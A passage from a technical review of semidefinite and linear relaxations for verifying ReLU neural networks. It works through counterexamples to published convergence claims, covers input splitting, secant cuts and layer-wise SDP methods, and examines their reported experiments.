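The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the midpoint is negative, raising y lowers the limit on |y|, but the optimum stays at y = u as long as l ≥ −3u. When l < −3u, the relaxation is loose. For example, on [−1.25, 0.25] it allows y = 0.0625 while its value for |y| is 0.5. This gives an activation of 0.28125, although the neuron never outputs more than 0.25.

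For a layer with a box of inputs, Azuma and colleagues assume that the weight matrix is the identity and that every neuron satisfies the midpoint condition. Each neuron in such a layer has its own input, so the worst case can be found one coordinate at a time. Their result is of little use for trained networks, because the neurons in those networks share inputs.

They also state that the relaxation is always exact for one hidden layer if the inputs form a ball. This cannot be right, because in one dimension a ball is an interval, and [−1.25, 0.25] is a counterexample. The proof writes the best input vectors as combinations of e and the activation vectors, with coefficients that depend on the activation vectors. It then projects the activation vectors onto the line through e but keeps the old coefficients, which may no longer be correct.

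### An error on a neuron that never switches

The relaxation can be loose even where the network is linear. For example, if two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [0, 1] and the output is the first minus the second, the true output is always 0. The relaxation can raise the first activation, z, while keeping the second at x, so the quantity to maximise is z − x.

On this interval the constraint on the input vector is |x|² ≤ x, and the largest z is (x + |x|)/2. The relaxed output is therefore at most

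(√x − x)/2,

which is largest at x = 0.25. There the relaxation allows z = 0.375, so its bound is 0.125 instead of 0. The midpoint of [0, 1] is positive, and the relaxation does find the exact maximum of z alone, which is 1. Whether it is exact depends on the objective as well as on the network and the inputs.

On [0, h] the same calculation gives an error of h/8, so splitting [0, 1] into p equal parts reduces the bound to 1/(8p), which comes from the part that touches zero. Ten parts give 0.0125 and a thousand give 0.000125, but no finite number of parts is enough to prove that the output is at most 0. Because the neuron is always on, the verifier can instead add the linear constraint z = x, which removes the error without any splitting.

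The triangle relaxation already includes this constraint when l = 0. If a verifier adds the triangle constraints to the semidefinite relaxation, its bound on each part is at least as tight as the linear program's. For a network with one hidden layer, splitting at every switching hyperplane then makes the semidefinite bound exact too.

### The rank-one gap and equal parts

Anderson and colleagues measure how far a relaxed solution is from rank one by adding up the slack of the inputs:

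g = Σᵢ (Xᵢᵢ − xᵢ²), summed over the input coordinates.

They call this the rank-one gap. Each term is the squared distance of an input vector from the line through e. The constraint on input i confines its vector to a ball of radius (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2 whose centre lies on that line, so the term is at most a quarter of the squared interval width. When a partition has several parts, indexed by j, they take the widest interval in each coordinate and obtain

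g ≤ ¼ Σᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − lᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)².

The same picture explains why splitting never worsens the semidefinite bound, a result proved for one hidden layer. A shorter interval gives a smaller ball inside the old one, so the split adds no new relaxed solutions.

They present g = 0 as a necessary condition for rank one. It is also sufficient. By Zhang's lemma, if every input vector lies on the line through e, the ReLU constraints put all activation vectors on that line too. Checking whether a solution has rank one therefore does not require the slack of the activations.

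Suppose the verifier splits only coordinate k, into p intervals. Their widths must add up to at least uₖ − lₖ, so the widest is at least (uₖ − lₖ)/p. Splitting the coordinate into equal intervals achieves this minimum and therefore minimises the bound on g.

They do not always minimise the actual error. In the example with two identical neurons, the error on a part [a, b] is (b − a)²/(8(a + b)), which is much smaller away from zero. Halving [0, 1] gives a bound of 0.0625, but splitting it at one third gives 0.042 because both parts then have the same error.

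Splitting one coordinate also leaves every other term of the sum unchanged. For a unit cube with n coordinates, the bound on g starts at n/4, and p parts along one coordinate reduce it only to

¼(n − 1 + 1/p²).

With 784 pixels, the bound starts at 196 and cannot fall below 195.75, however large p is. Reducing it to n/(4p²) requires splitting the input into pⁿ boxes, each at most 1/p wide in every coordinate. Halving each of the 784 coordinates already produces about 10²³⁶ boxes. Cuts that directly reduce the matrix slack avoid this growth in the number of boxes.

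The bound on g can greatly exceed g. It is positive on every box of positive width, even when the optimal matrix has rank one. A verifier may therefore reach f* long before the bound becomes small, but the bound does not predict when.

### Convergence on a refined grid

When the box contains a single input, l = u in every coordinate. The balls shrink to points on the line through e, so all input vectors are collinear, and by Zhang's lemma the relaxation returns the network's true output for any number of layers.

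For one hidden layer, the geometry also gives a rate. As with the linear relaxation, the gap is at most the weighted sum of the amounts by which the relaxed activations exceed the true ones, taken over the neurons with positive output weights cᵢ. For one such neuron with weight vector wᵢ and pre-activation y, the excess is at most half the difference between the length of y's vector and the absolute value of y. This is no more than half the vector's distance from the line through e, which in turn is at most ‖wᵢ‖√g. Hence

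f̂ − f* ≤ ½ √g Σ cᵢ‖wᵢ‖, summed over the neurons with cᵢ > 0.

On a box with diagonal d, the bound on g gives √g ≤ d/2, so the gap is at most d/4 times the same sum. Halving every side of every box halves this bound on the gap. For the two identical neurons on [0, h], the bound is h/4, twice the actual gap.

The estimate extends to deeper networks because, under the ReLU constraints, an activation vector is never further from the line through e than its pre-activation vector is. Each layer's weights enlarge the constant, but the error still shrinks in proportion to the diagonal. Refining a grid in every coordinate therefore makes the bounds converge to f*. The bounds from branch-and-bound also converge to f* if it repeatedly splits the part with the worst bound by halving its longest edge.

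### A coordinate rule that can stall

Anderson and colleagues choose the coordinate to split by a different rule. They derive a bound on the relaxation error in which each positive output weight multiplies

q = max |value| that any input coordinate can take on the box.

As in their linear rule, they drop a second term that depends on the diameter of the input set. The resulting rule halves the coordinate interval that reaches furthest from zero.

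The quantity q measures the size of the inputs, not the width of the box. On [0.9, 1], q equals 1 even though the error in the two-neuron example is less than 0.001. The paper's theorem also shows that a split by this rule lowers q on only one half and leaves it unchanged on the other, so the larger of the two guarantees does not improve.

The rule can even prevent convergence. Suppose the example with two identical neurons has a second input x₂ in [1, 2] that does not affect the output. On every part, the interval for x₂ extends beyond 1 while the interval for x ends at 1, so the rule always splits x₂. The relaxation gives 0.125 on every part, so the bounds stay at 0.125, although f* = 0. Splitting the widest interval instead would restore convergence, because it would eventually split x too.

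### When split semidefinite programs beat split linear programs

Anderson and colleagues first compare the methods on the Wisconsin breast cancer network, which has 30 inputs and one hidden layer. In some settings, the split semidefinite relaxation certified around 20% more test inputs than either version of the split linear relaxation. The doubts about the linear results also apply to the semidefinite results, because both used the same 15 inputs and the same branch-and-bound loop.

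Two further experiments use random weights and compare each relaxation before and after a single split into two parts. In one, the network has between 5 and 100 inputs, followed by layers of 100 and 5 neurons, and every input can change by up to 0.5. With normally distributed weights and 5 inputs, the split lowered the semidefinite bound by 12%, from 16.82 to 14.83. The improvement was 2% with 10 inputs and below 0.5% with 20 or more. With uniformly distributed weights, the improvement fell from 3–5% for the two smallest networks to about 1% or less for the larger ones.

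This decline fits the bound on the rank-one gap. All n input intervals have width 1, so halving one reduces the bound on g by a fraction 3/(4n), which is 15% for 5 inputs but only 0.75% for 100.

Anderson and colleagues say splitting improves the linear bound by a roughly constant 5% to 10%. In their figures, only seven of the twelve networks fall in that range, and the other five improve by 0% to 3.4%. Splitting still helped the linear relaxation more than the semidefinite one on most of the larger networks. But even without a split, the semidefinite bound was tighter than the split linear bound on all twelve. For 100 inputs and normally distributed weights, the unsplit semidefinite bound was 383.63 and the split linear bound was 2,175.87. The semidefinite program took 5 seconds, and the two linear programs together took less than 2 seconds.

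The last experiment keeps 5 inputs and adds hidden layers of 10 neurons each:

| Hidden layers | Linear | Linear, split | Semidefinite | Semidefinite, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 7.03 | 4.70 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 44.89 | 2.42 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 626.96 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 34.36 |
| 4 | 5,229.32 | 5,229.32 | 179.79 | 167.34 |
| 5 | 37,625.91 | 37,625.86 | 628.78 | 561.60 |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 326,743.34 | 3,245.41 | 3,050.69 |

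With one hidden layer, the split improves the linear bound by 31% and the semidefinite bound by 1%. With three or more layers, the split has almost no effect on the linear bound but still lowers the semidefinite bound by 5% to 11%. Anderson and colleagues explain that the linear relaxation's errors compound from layer to layer, while the semidefinite matrix couples the layers. The extra computing time is modest here. With six hidden layers, the split semidefinite bound took 2.35 seconds and the split linear bound took 1.35 seconds.

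Based on these results, they recommend split linear programs for shallow, wide networks and split semidefinite programs for deep, narrow ones. The first recommendation is based on computing time, since the semidefinite bounds were tighter at every size they tested. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same time. With 80 inputs and normal weights, the split semidefinite bound took about as long as ten unsplit linear programs, so a linear verifier could have split the input box into many more parts in that time.

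The evidence for the second recommendation is weak, because each row of the table comes from one random network and the comparison includes only relaxed bounds. Without f*, a bound that is 6% lower could mean that the split removed most of the relaxation gap or very little of it. The smallest network has at most 15 ReLU neurons, so solving at most 32,768 linear programs would have given its f* exactly.

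## Adding secant cuts to the semidefinite relaxation

When the input has hundreds of coordinates, shrinking every box takes far too many boxes. Ma and Sojoudi keep the input set whole and use linear cuts to remove matrix slack. Their method solves a sequence of semidefinite programs, each with more cuts than the last. The bounds never rise, and they stay at or above f* because the cuts are valid. Ma and Sojoudi also claim that the bounds converge to f*, but their proof fails, and the convergence theorems in the optimisation literature cover different procedures.

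### A parabola in every direction

Take a vector φ with one entry for each input and activation, and let

t = φᵀx and s = φᵀXφ.

Here t is a weighted sum of the variables, and s is the relaxation's value for its square. In a real run of the network, s = t². The semidefinite constraint guarantees only that s ≥ t², so the point (t, s) can lie on or above the parabola s = t². The difference s − t² is the slack in the direction φ.

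Requiring X − xxᵀ to have no positive eigenvalue would supply the missing half of the equation X = xxᵀ. This would add s ≤ t² for every φ and close the relaxation gap. But a convex program cannot contain this constraint, because the points on or below a parabola do not form a convex set. For example, (t, s) = (−1, 1) and (1, 1) both satisfy s ≤ t², but their midpoint (0, 1) does not.

It would be enough to impose s ≤ t² in n directions that form a basis, where n is the number of variables. If a positive semidefinite matrix M has φᵀMφ = 0, then Mφ = 0, and a matrix that maps every basis vector to zero is zero.

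### Which product cuts are redundant

A common way to tighten such a relaxation is to multiply two valid linear inequalities and replace each product of variables with the matching entry of X. For a neuron with pre-activation y and output z, multiplying the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y by themselves and each other gives z² ≥ 0, z(z − y) ≥ 0 and (z − y)² ≥ 0. The relaxation already contains the equation z(z − y) = 0, and Ma and Sojoudi prove that the relaxation also implies the last inequality. For the direction in which t = z − y, the relaxed value of (z − y)² is s, and s ≥ t² ≥ 0. The same argument shows that the relaxed value of z² is nonnegative.

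They conclude that product cuts only add computing time. That is true of these three products, but products of other inequalities can help a great deal. In the earlier example with two identical neurons and an input x in [0, 1], the relaxation gives 0.125 instead of 0. Suppose we multiply z − x ≥ 0 by the input bound x ≥ 0. In terms of vectors, the new cut is z·x ≥ x·x, and the ReLU constraint is z·z = z·x. Therefore

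|z − x|² = z·z − 2z·x + x·x = x·x − z·x ≤ 0,

so z = x, and the bound is exactly 0. For the max network, the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 lowers the semidefinite bound from 1.21 to 1.125.

The activations of two different neurons are both nonnegative, so their product is too, but a positive semidefinite matrix can have negative entries off the diagonal. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) notes that Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation does not require these entries to be nonnegative. *(DNN)^2* (2026) cites experiments in which omitting the nonnegativity constraints produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

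### Secants in place of the parabola

Ma and Sojoudi took their main idea from Saxena, Bonami and Lee (2008), in *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs*, who developed it for general problems with quadratic constraints. For a chosen direction φ, the verifier first solves two auxiliary semidefinite programs to find the smallest and largest values of t, called l and u. It then places Q dividing points in [l, u], which makes Q + 1 pieces. On a piece [a, b], the straight line through (a, a²) and (b, b²) lies on or above the parabola, so every true point with t in that piece satisfies

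s ≤ (a + b)t − ab.

This line, the secant, exceeds the parabola by (t − a)(b − t). The gap is largest at the midpoint of the piece, where it equals h²/4 for a piece of width h. On an interval of length 2, the error with a single secant can reach 1. With Q = 5, each piece has width 1/3 and the error is at most 1/36, about 0.028. With Q = 20, the width is 2/21 and the error is at most 1/441, about 0.0023.

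Ma and Sojoudi prove that equal spacing minimises the total area between the secants and the parabola. The area over a piece of width h is h³/6, and for a fixed total width, the sum of these areas is smallest when all the pieces have equal width. Equal spacing also minimises the largest error. As Q grows, the secants approach the parabola, and in the limit they recover the constraint s ≤ t².

If φ selects a single input x, the secant inequality is the interval constraint x² ≤ (a + b)x − ab, which a verifier gets by splitting the input box. The secants extend this constraint to directions that mix inputs with hidden activations.

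### A linear program that searches for a cut

A true point satisfies the secant inequality for its own piece but may violate those for other pieces. The secants therefore form a disjunction, a list of constraints joined by "or". A convex program cannot contain a disjunction either, but it can contain any linear inequality that holds on every piece. Together, these inequalities describe the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

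Let χ be the list of all entries of x and X, and let χ* be the current relaxed optimum, the candidate. The linear program searches for coefficients α and a number β such that αᵀχ ≥ β holds on every piece and fails at χ*. Its other unknowns are nonnegative multipliers that combine each piece's constraints into a proof that the inequality holds there. The program minimises αᵀχ* − β, with a normalisation that keeps the coefficients bounded. If the minimum is negative, the inequality is a cut that removes the candidate. Otherwise the candidate satisfies every linear inequality that holds on all pieces.

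The max network shows how this can work. At its semidefinite optimum, x₁ = x₂ = 0.854, and the relaxed value s of (x₁ − x₂)² is 0.5. We can use the direction t = x₁ − x₂, which ranges over [−1, 1], and divide its range at 0. (The algorithm would choose a direction that also involves the activation z.) The two secants give s ≤ −t on the left half and s ≤ t on the right, so s ≤ |t| on both.

Looking only at t and s, no cut removes the candidate, because (0, 0.5) is the midpoint of (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which both satisfy s ≤ |t|. But the linear program also uses the input bounds. Neither input exceeds 1, so |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 2 − x₁ − x₂, and therefore

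s ≤ 2 − x₁ − x₂

on both halves. At the candidate the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.293, so this cut removes it. The relaxed output is now at most (S + √(2 − S))/2, where S = x₁ + x₂. This is largest at S = 1.75, where it equals 1.125.

With more dividing points, the best bound from this one direction is easy to calculate, because a linear objective has the same maximum over the pieces as over their convex hull. On the piece [0, h], the output is at most 1 + (√(ht) − t)/2, which has a maximum of 1 + h/8.

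| Dividing points Q | Spacing h | Largest secant error | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.207 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.028 | 1.042 |
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 1.013 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.0023 | 1.023 |

Going from 19 equally spaced points to 20 makes the bound worse, because an even number puts the neuron's switching point, 0, in the middle of a piece instead of at its end. Equal spacing minimises the area under the secants, but that doesn't necessarily minimise the bound. The error from this direction shrinks only in proportion to h, so no finite Q brings the bound down to the true value of 1.

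The semidefinite constraint is equivalent to infinitely many linear inequalities, so a linear program can contain only an approximation of it. Ma and Sojoudi's statement that every constraint of the relaxation becomes linear once X replaces xxᵀ is therefore wrong for this constraint. Saxena and colleagues explicitly use such an approximation. For a related class of convex problems, Kılınç, Linderoth and Luedtke (2010), in *Effective Separation of Disjunctive Cuts for Convex Mixed Integer Nonlinear Programs*, show that a sequence of linear programs matches the strongest nonlinear cut only in the limit. A single linear program may therefore fail to find a cut just because its approximation is too coarse.

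Saxena and colleagues require α to equal the combination of constraints, but Ma and Sojoudi require only that α be at least as large in every entry. This weaker condition guarantees that a cut is valid only if no entry of χ is negative in a real run of the network. Activations are never negative, but inputs can be, so the verifier should either shift the inputs to make them nonnegative first or require equality.

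### The algorithm round by round

For each rival class, the method runs as follows:

1. Solve the semidefinite relaxation and take its optimum as the candidate.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the candidate's matrix slack, X − xxᵀ, whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold γ.
3. For each of these eigenvectors, find the range of t, place the Q dividing points and solve the linear program. Keep the cut if there is one.
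4. Solve the semidefinite program again with all the cuts found so far, and return to step 2 with the new candidate.

For a unit eigenvector, the eigenvalue is the slack s − t² in that direction, so the candidate violates s ≤ t² the most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

Ma and Sojoudi's pseudocode takes the positive eigenvalues of xxᵀ − X, which has the wrong sign. The relaxation requires X − xxᵀ to be positive semidefinite, so xxᵀ − X never has a positive eigenvalue. As written, the pseudocode would never add a cut and would return the original semidefinite bound. Saxena and colleagues have the correct sign. The experiments did produce cuts, so the error is probably only in the text.

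Directions with a large slack are not always the best, because the secant error grows with the square of the interval's width. Saxena and colleagues therefore also tried combining several eigenvectors into a direction in which t has a narrow range. Finding such a direction requires solving a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009), a survey that describes their method, suggests dividing the interval at its midpoint, whereas Saxena and colleagues divide it at the candidate's value of t, which makes the secant error zero there.

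### A point that no cut removes

Ma and Sojoudi claim that the bounds never rise and never fall below f*. They also claim that if the linear program finds a cut, the bound strictly decreases under either of two conditions, and that with γ = 0 the bounds converge to f* as the number of rounds and Q go to infinity.

The claim that the bounds never rise is correct, because each semidefinite program keeps all the constraints of the previous one. The bounds also stay at or above f* as long as every cut is valid. The claim that they reach f* relies on the corollary that, if the slack has a positive eigenvalue, the linear program for Q → ∞ always finds a cut in the direction of the matching eigenvector.

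The parabola s = t² on [−1, 1] is a counterexample to the corollary. The point (t, s) = (0, 1) violates s ≤ t² by 1, but it is the midpoint of (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which both lie on the parabola. A linear inequality that holds at two points also holds at their midpoint, so no valid cut removes (0, 1), however closely the secants follow the parabola. Valid cuts can shrink the relaxed region no further than the convex hull of the parabola, which contains every point with t² ≤ s ≤ 1.

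Splitting the interval at 0 does remove the point (t, s) = (0, 1). The secants on the two halves are s ≤ −t and s ≤ t, and both require s ≤ 0 at t = 0. Splitting works because the relaxation on each half does not have to contain averages of points from different halves.

Yet the surviving point does not loosen the bound, since the largest value of s is 1 both on the true parabola and in the relaxation. The same happens with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x. Its maximum on [−1, 1] is 1, and the semidefinite bound is the length of the input's vector, which is also at most 1. The network reaches this maximum at both x = −1 and x = 1, and the optimal relaxed matrices are the averages of the matrices for these two runs. By symmetry, an interior-point solver converges to the midpoint, where x = 0 and the relaxed square of x is 1. The slack there, summed over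 the input and both activations, is 1.5, and no cut can reduce it.

Zero slack is therefore sufficient for an exact bound but not necessary. Whenever a network has two different worst-case inputs, every convex relaxation allows the averages of the two runs, which have value f* but positive slack. A verifier that stops only when the slack reaches zero may therefore never stop, even if its bound is already exact.

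Ma and Sojoudi also offer a geometric explanation, in which the cuts turn the variables' vectors towards the fixed unit vector e, which would restore Zhang's collinearity condition. But they argue from the secant inequality on a single piece, while a cut enforces only what holds for averages over all pieces. In the absolute-value network, the input's vector is perpendicular to e and remains so after the cuts are added.

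### Why falling bounds may stop short

The argument for strict decrease also has problems. One of its two conditions is that the objective vector, padded with zeros, lies in the null space of the bordered matrix P. Since the first row of P is (1, xᵀ), this condition implies that the relaxed output is 0. The property is then already certified, so a better bound is unnecessary.

The other condition, Q → ∞, does not guarantee that the bound decreases. Suppose the output does not depend on two inputs x₂ and x₃ in [0, 1], and the bound already equals f*. The solver may still return the same vectors for x₂ and x₃ as it did for the two inputs of the max network. The cut s ≤ 2 − x₂ − x₃ removes this solution, but other solutions with the same value remain, so the bound does not change.

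Even a bound that falls in every round can converge to the wrong number. Owen and Mehrotra (2000), in *A disjunctive cutting plane procedure for general mixed-integer linear programs*, give an example with two whole-number variables. The task is to maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to

8x₁ + 12x₂ ≤ 27,  8x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 18,  x₁ ≥ 0,  x₂ ≥ 0.

The true maximum is 2. Dropping the whole-number requirement raises it to 2.875, at x₁ = 1.875 and x₂ = 1. Each round picks a variable that is fractional at the current optimum and adds a cut that holds both where the variable is at most the whole number below that value and where it is at least the whole number above. The bounds converge to 2.25.

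The points (2.25, 0) and (0, 2.25) are the obstacle. Only a cut from the disjunction "x₁ ≤ 2 or x₁ ≥ 3" can remove the first, and the algorithm uses that disjunction only if the current optimum has x₁ strictly between 2 and 3. This never happens, because each new cut creates another corner whose coordinates sum to more than 2.25, and at the optimum neither variable exceeds 2. Ma and Sojoudi's algorithm also creates cuts only at the current optimum. The example shows that their conclusion cannot follow from decreasing bounds alone, but it doesn't prove that their algorithm stalls, because it concerns a different kind of disjunction.

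Owen and Mehrotra repair their method by adding cuts at every corner whose value is within a fixed distance of the optimum. They prove that this version comes within any chosen tolerance of the true value after finitely many rounds. Their proof requires the feasible region to be a polytope, which has finitely many corners. The feasible set of a semidefinite program usually has infinitely many extreme points, so the repair does not carry over directly. *Finite Disjunctive Programming Characterizations for General Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2009) uses a search tree to choose the disjunctions and reaches an optimal integer solution in finitely many rounds. It requires bounded integer variables, but the variable t in the secant method is continuous.

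### Exactness by adding one parabola at a time

The published result closest to Ma and Sojoudi's claim is a theorem by Saxena and colleagues. Their procedure starts with the semidefinite relaxation and n mutually perpendicular directions. The first step imposes s ≤ t² in the first direction and takes the convex hull of the points that satisfy it. Each later step does the same to the previous hull, using the next direction. After n steps, the result is exactly the convex hull of the true points, so maximising any linear objective over it gives f*. This holds for any choice of perpendicular directions, taken in any order.

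The theorem builds on *Sequential Convexification in Reverse Convex and Disjunctive Programming* (Balas, Tama and Tind, 1986), which establishes when a convex hull can be built one constraint at a time. The procedure does not work for every problem. In an example with three jobs on one machine, the constraints set how far apart each pair of jobs must start. After the procedure has imposed the constraints for all three pairs, it still allows the starting times 2, 2 and 0, which are not an average of feasible schedules.

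The procedure works for the parabola because the relaxation already guarantees s ≥ t², so any relaxed point that also satisfies s ≤ t² must lie on the parabola. If a line segment runs from a point that violates the new constraint to one that satisfies it, the segment meets the boundary only at its far end, which already satisfies all the constraints imposed so far. This satisfies the condition that Balas and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient.

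Ma and Sojoudi's algorithm adds at most one cut each time it processes a direction, whereas the theorem requires the full convex hull, which may need infinitely many cuts. As printed, the algorithm's linear program also contains only the constraints of the original relaxation, but the theorem requires each step to start from the previous hull, so that later constraints can build on earlier ones. In their experiments, Saxena and colleagues copied the accumulated cuts into the linear program every third round.

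When Q is finite, a relaxed point can satisfy a secant inequality strictly without lying on the parabola, so the argument that the condition of Balas and colleagues always holds no longer applies. For a fixed Q, there is no theorem that n steps are enough, even if each step computes the full hull of the secant pieces.

The exact procedure may also be slow, even though it finishes in n steps. Saxena and colleagues suspect that optimising with even one constraint s ≤ t² is NP-hard. Their theorem shows that cuts can in principle replace the missing constraints without losing exactness, but it gives no practical limit on how many cuts a verifier would need.

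### The Iris experiments

Ma and Sojoudi tested the algorithm on networks trained on the Iris data, with four inputs and a test accuracy of 99%. They allowed ten rounds of cuts. Each input could change by up to 0.15 in the networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and by up to 0.075 in those with 15. They compared the algorithm with the original semidefinite relaxation and a penalty method by Luo and colleagues, which penalizes slack only in the direction of the objective.

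The table gives the percentage of inputs certified, followed by the average trace gap. The trace gap is the sum of the slack over all inputs and activations.

| Hidden layers | Q | No cuts | Secant cuts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100%, 4.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 100%, 4.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 100%, 0.48 |
| 10 | 5 | 0%, 31.15 | 80%, 27.09 | 0%, 20.42 |
| 15 | 5 | 0%, 491.71 | 60%, 61.1 | 0%, 228.68 |
| 15 | 20 | 0%, 513.71 | 100%, 70.05 | 0%, 198.79 |

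With 5 hidden layers, the relaxation had almost no slack for the cuts to remove. In the deeper networks, it certified none of the inputs without cuts and most or all of them with cuts. Adding cuts can therefore tighten a useless bound enough to give a proof, at least for networks with very few input variables.

The samples were probably very small. Ma and Sojoudi plot the bounds for five inputs per network and report running times for five, and every percentage in the table is a multiple of 20. If the percentages come from the same five inputs, the 10-layer result is four successes out of five, and the two 15-layer results differ by two inputs.

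Ma and Sojoudi interpret the improvement from Q = 5 to Q = 20 as empirical support for their convergence claim. But the two rows also have different trace gaps without cuts, 491.71 and 513.71. Q plays no part in the original relaxation, so the rows must differ in something else too. They may come from different networks, since the paper refers to the 15-layer cases as two networks when it describes the input changes.

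Certification requires only a bound of at most 0, so certifying an input does not show that its bound is exact. In the last row, the method certified every input while an average trace gap of about 70 remained. This gap does not show that the bounds were loose, since a bound can be exact even when the trace gap is positive. Without f*, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the bounds were exact.

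The trace gap is also a poor predictor of which method certifies more inputs. With 10 hidden layers, the penalty method reduced the gap to 20.42, compared with 27.09 for the cuts, but certified no inputs. With 15 layers, the run that certified every input ended with a larger trace gap than the run that certified 60%. The trace gap counts slack in all directions equally, but only slack that can raise the objective affects the bound.

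Each input took 143 to 166 seconds on the 10-layer network, and the linear programs accounted for 85 to 100 seconds of that, or about 60%. The size of these programs is the main obstacle to larger networks. With n variables, χ has n + n² entries, which is 10,100 for n = 100, and the program needs a separate set of multipliers for each piece. Raising Q from 5 to 20 increases the number of pieces from 6 to 21. Ma and Sojoudi suggest that a specialised solver could exploit the many zeros in these programs. They do not compare the method with splitting on the same networks, so it is unclear whether cuts are a better use of the time.

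Saxena and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the relaxation's bounds and the best known values such cuts can close. They used 129 general optimisation problems with at most 50 variables and stopped after an hour or when they found no more cuts. They started from a linear relaxation with product cuts. Approximating the semidefinite constraint closed 25% of the gap on average, and adding cuts from the secants raised this to 76%. Using the secant inequality directly, without the linear program that combines the pieces, closed only 44%. Choosing narrower directions raised the average from 76% to 81%, but the method still closed more than 99.99% of the gap on only 23 problems and less than a quarter of it on 13.

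## Two layer-by-layer semidefinite methods and their different limits

Ma and Sojoudi's cuts act on a single matrix that covers the whole network, so their method is practical only for small networks. Two AAAI 2023 papers start from a relaxation with much smaller matrices. *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio) presents a method whose bounds converge to the optimum of a stronger relaxation, but that optimum may still lie above f*. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) presents a method that splits the problem into parts. Its bounds can converge to f*, though the number of parts may be enormous.

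### One matrix for each pair of layers

Each layer of a feed-forward network depends only on the layer before it, so the constraints of the semidefinite relaxation never involve products of activations from non-adjacent layers, such as layers 1 and 4. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) uses this to replace the single large matrix with a small positive semidefinite matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. Two neighbouring matrices share a layer, and consistency constraints force them to agree on the values and products within it.

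This decomposition doesn't loosen the bound. If the smaller matrices are positive semidefinite and agree where they overlap, a theorem about partially specified matrices guarantees that the missing entries can be filled in to make the full matrix positive semidefinite. For a network with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the decomposition replaces a single matrix of 7,953 rows with matrices for pairs of layers, the largest of which has 2,049 rows.

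Batten and colleagues also add the upper side of each neuron's triangle, which makes their bound at least as tight as those from the triangle relaxation and the original semidefinite relaxation. The triangle constraints fix the output of every always-off neuron at zero, so the verifier can delete those neurons from the matrices.

The result, called LayerSDP or the layer relaxation, solved 4.5 to 200 times faster than the single-matrix relaxation on the networks that Batten and colleagues tested. It also certified more images. On the 6×100 network, which has hidden layers of 100 neurons, the layer relaxation certified 75% of images and the single matrix without triangle constraints certified 52%, according to the 2023 papers. Since the decomposition leaves the optimum unchanged, the triangle constraints must account for the tighter bound.

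The consistency constraints also affect the certified share. Their number grows with the square of the layer width, so Batten and colleagues tried a faster version that makes neighbouring matrices agree on the activations but not on their products. The share fell from 75% to 24% on the 6×100 network and from 92% to 33% on a 6×200 network.

### One extra equation for each pair of layers

The layer relaxation still allows matrix slack. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio remove this slack in one chosen direction for each pair of layers by adding the constraint s = t², where, as before, t is a weighted sum of the variables and s is the relaxed value of its square.

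To choose directions, the method sums the differences yⱼ − zⱼ over the always-on neurons in the later layer of each pair except the last. Every difference is zero in a real run, and the triangle constraints already make each one zero in the relaxation. But the relaxed square of the sum can still be positive, because the matrix may assign mismatched products to yⱼ and zⱼ. The paper also adds a constant, set to 1 in the experiments, which does not affect the slack.

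These constraints are linear for all pairs except the last, although Lan and colleagues present them as non-convex. Because t is known in advance, s = t² sets a linear combination of matrix entries equal to a constant. A verifier could add this equation directly to the layer relaxation. It could instead substitute yⱼ for zⱼ in every product, which satisfies the equation automatically and removes the neuron from the matrix.

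For the last pair, t is the network's output, the quantity to maximise. Its value is unknown, so s = t² is non-convex here. The non-convexity involves only this one number, so once the verifier fixes t at some value δ, the equation becomes s = δ², and checking whether a relaxed solution with this output exists is a convex problem.

### The auxiliary problem and the step towards the limit

The algorithm searches for the largest output at which all these equations can hold. It starts with a target δ equal to the layer relaxation's bound. Stated for maximisation, each round then solves an auxiliary semidefinite program that minimises

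s − 2δt + δ² = (s − t²) + (t − δ)²

under the constraints of the layer relaxation and t ≤ δ. The left side is linear in s and t, so the program is convex. The right side shows what it measures: the slack in the output direction plus the squared distance between the output and the target. The program also adds the relaxed squares from the earlier pairs, multiplied by a large weight α.

If the optimum J of this program is zero, the target is attainable and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it lowers the target to δ − √J and solves the program again.

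This step never lowers the target below t*, the optimum of the strengthened relaxation (the layer relaxation with all the new equations). At the solution of that relaxation, the slack and the penalties for the earlier pairs are zero, so the auxiliary objective equals (δ − t*)². The minimum J can't be larger than this, so δ − √J ≥ t*. Since t* ≥ f*, every target is also at or above f*.

The targets also converge to t*. They decrease and are bounded below, so the steps √J must shrink to zero. In the limit there is a relaxed solution with J = 0, which satisfies all the new equations and has an output equal to the limiting target. The limiting target cannot exceed t*, because t* is the largest output consistent with the equations.

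The paper proves the same limit and reports that its experiments reached it in finitely many rounds, but it leaves open how many rounds the method can need. After each round, the reported bound is the value of t in the auxiliary solution. The next target is also a valid bound and is never looser than t, because √J is at least δ − t.

The proof assumes that the solver finds J exactly. The experiments used α = 100,000, so an error of 10⁻⁸ in the penalty terms can change J by 10⁻³ and the target by about 0.03. A verifier that relies on small margins would need to check the solver's answer before taking the step.

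### Why the limit can be above the true value

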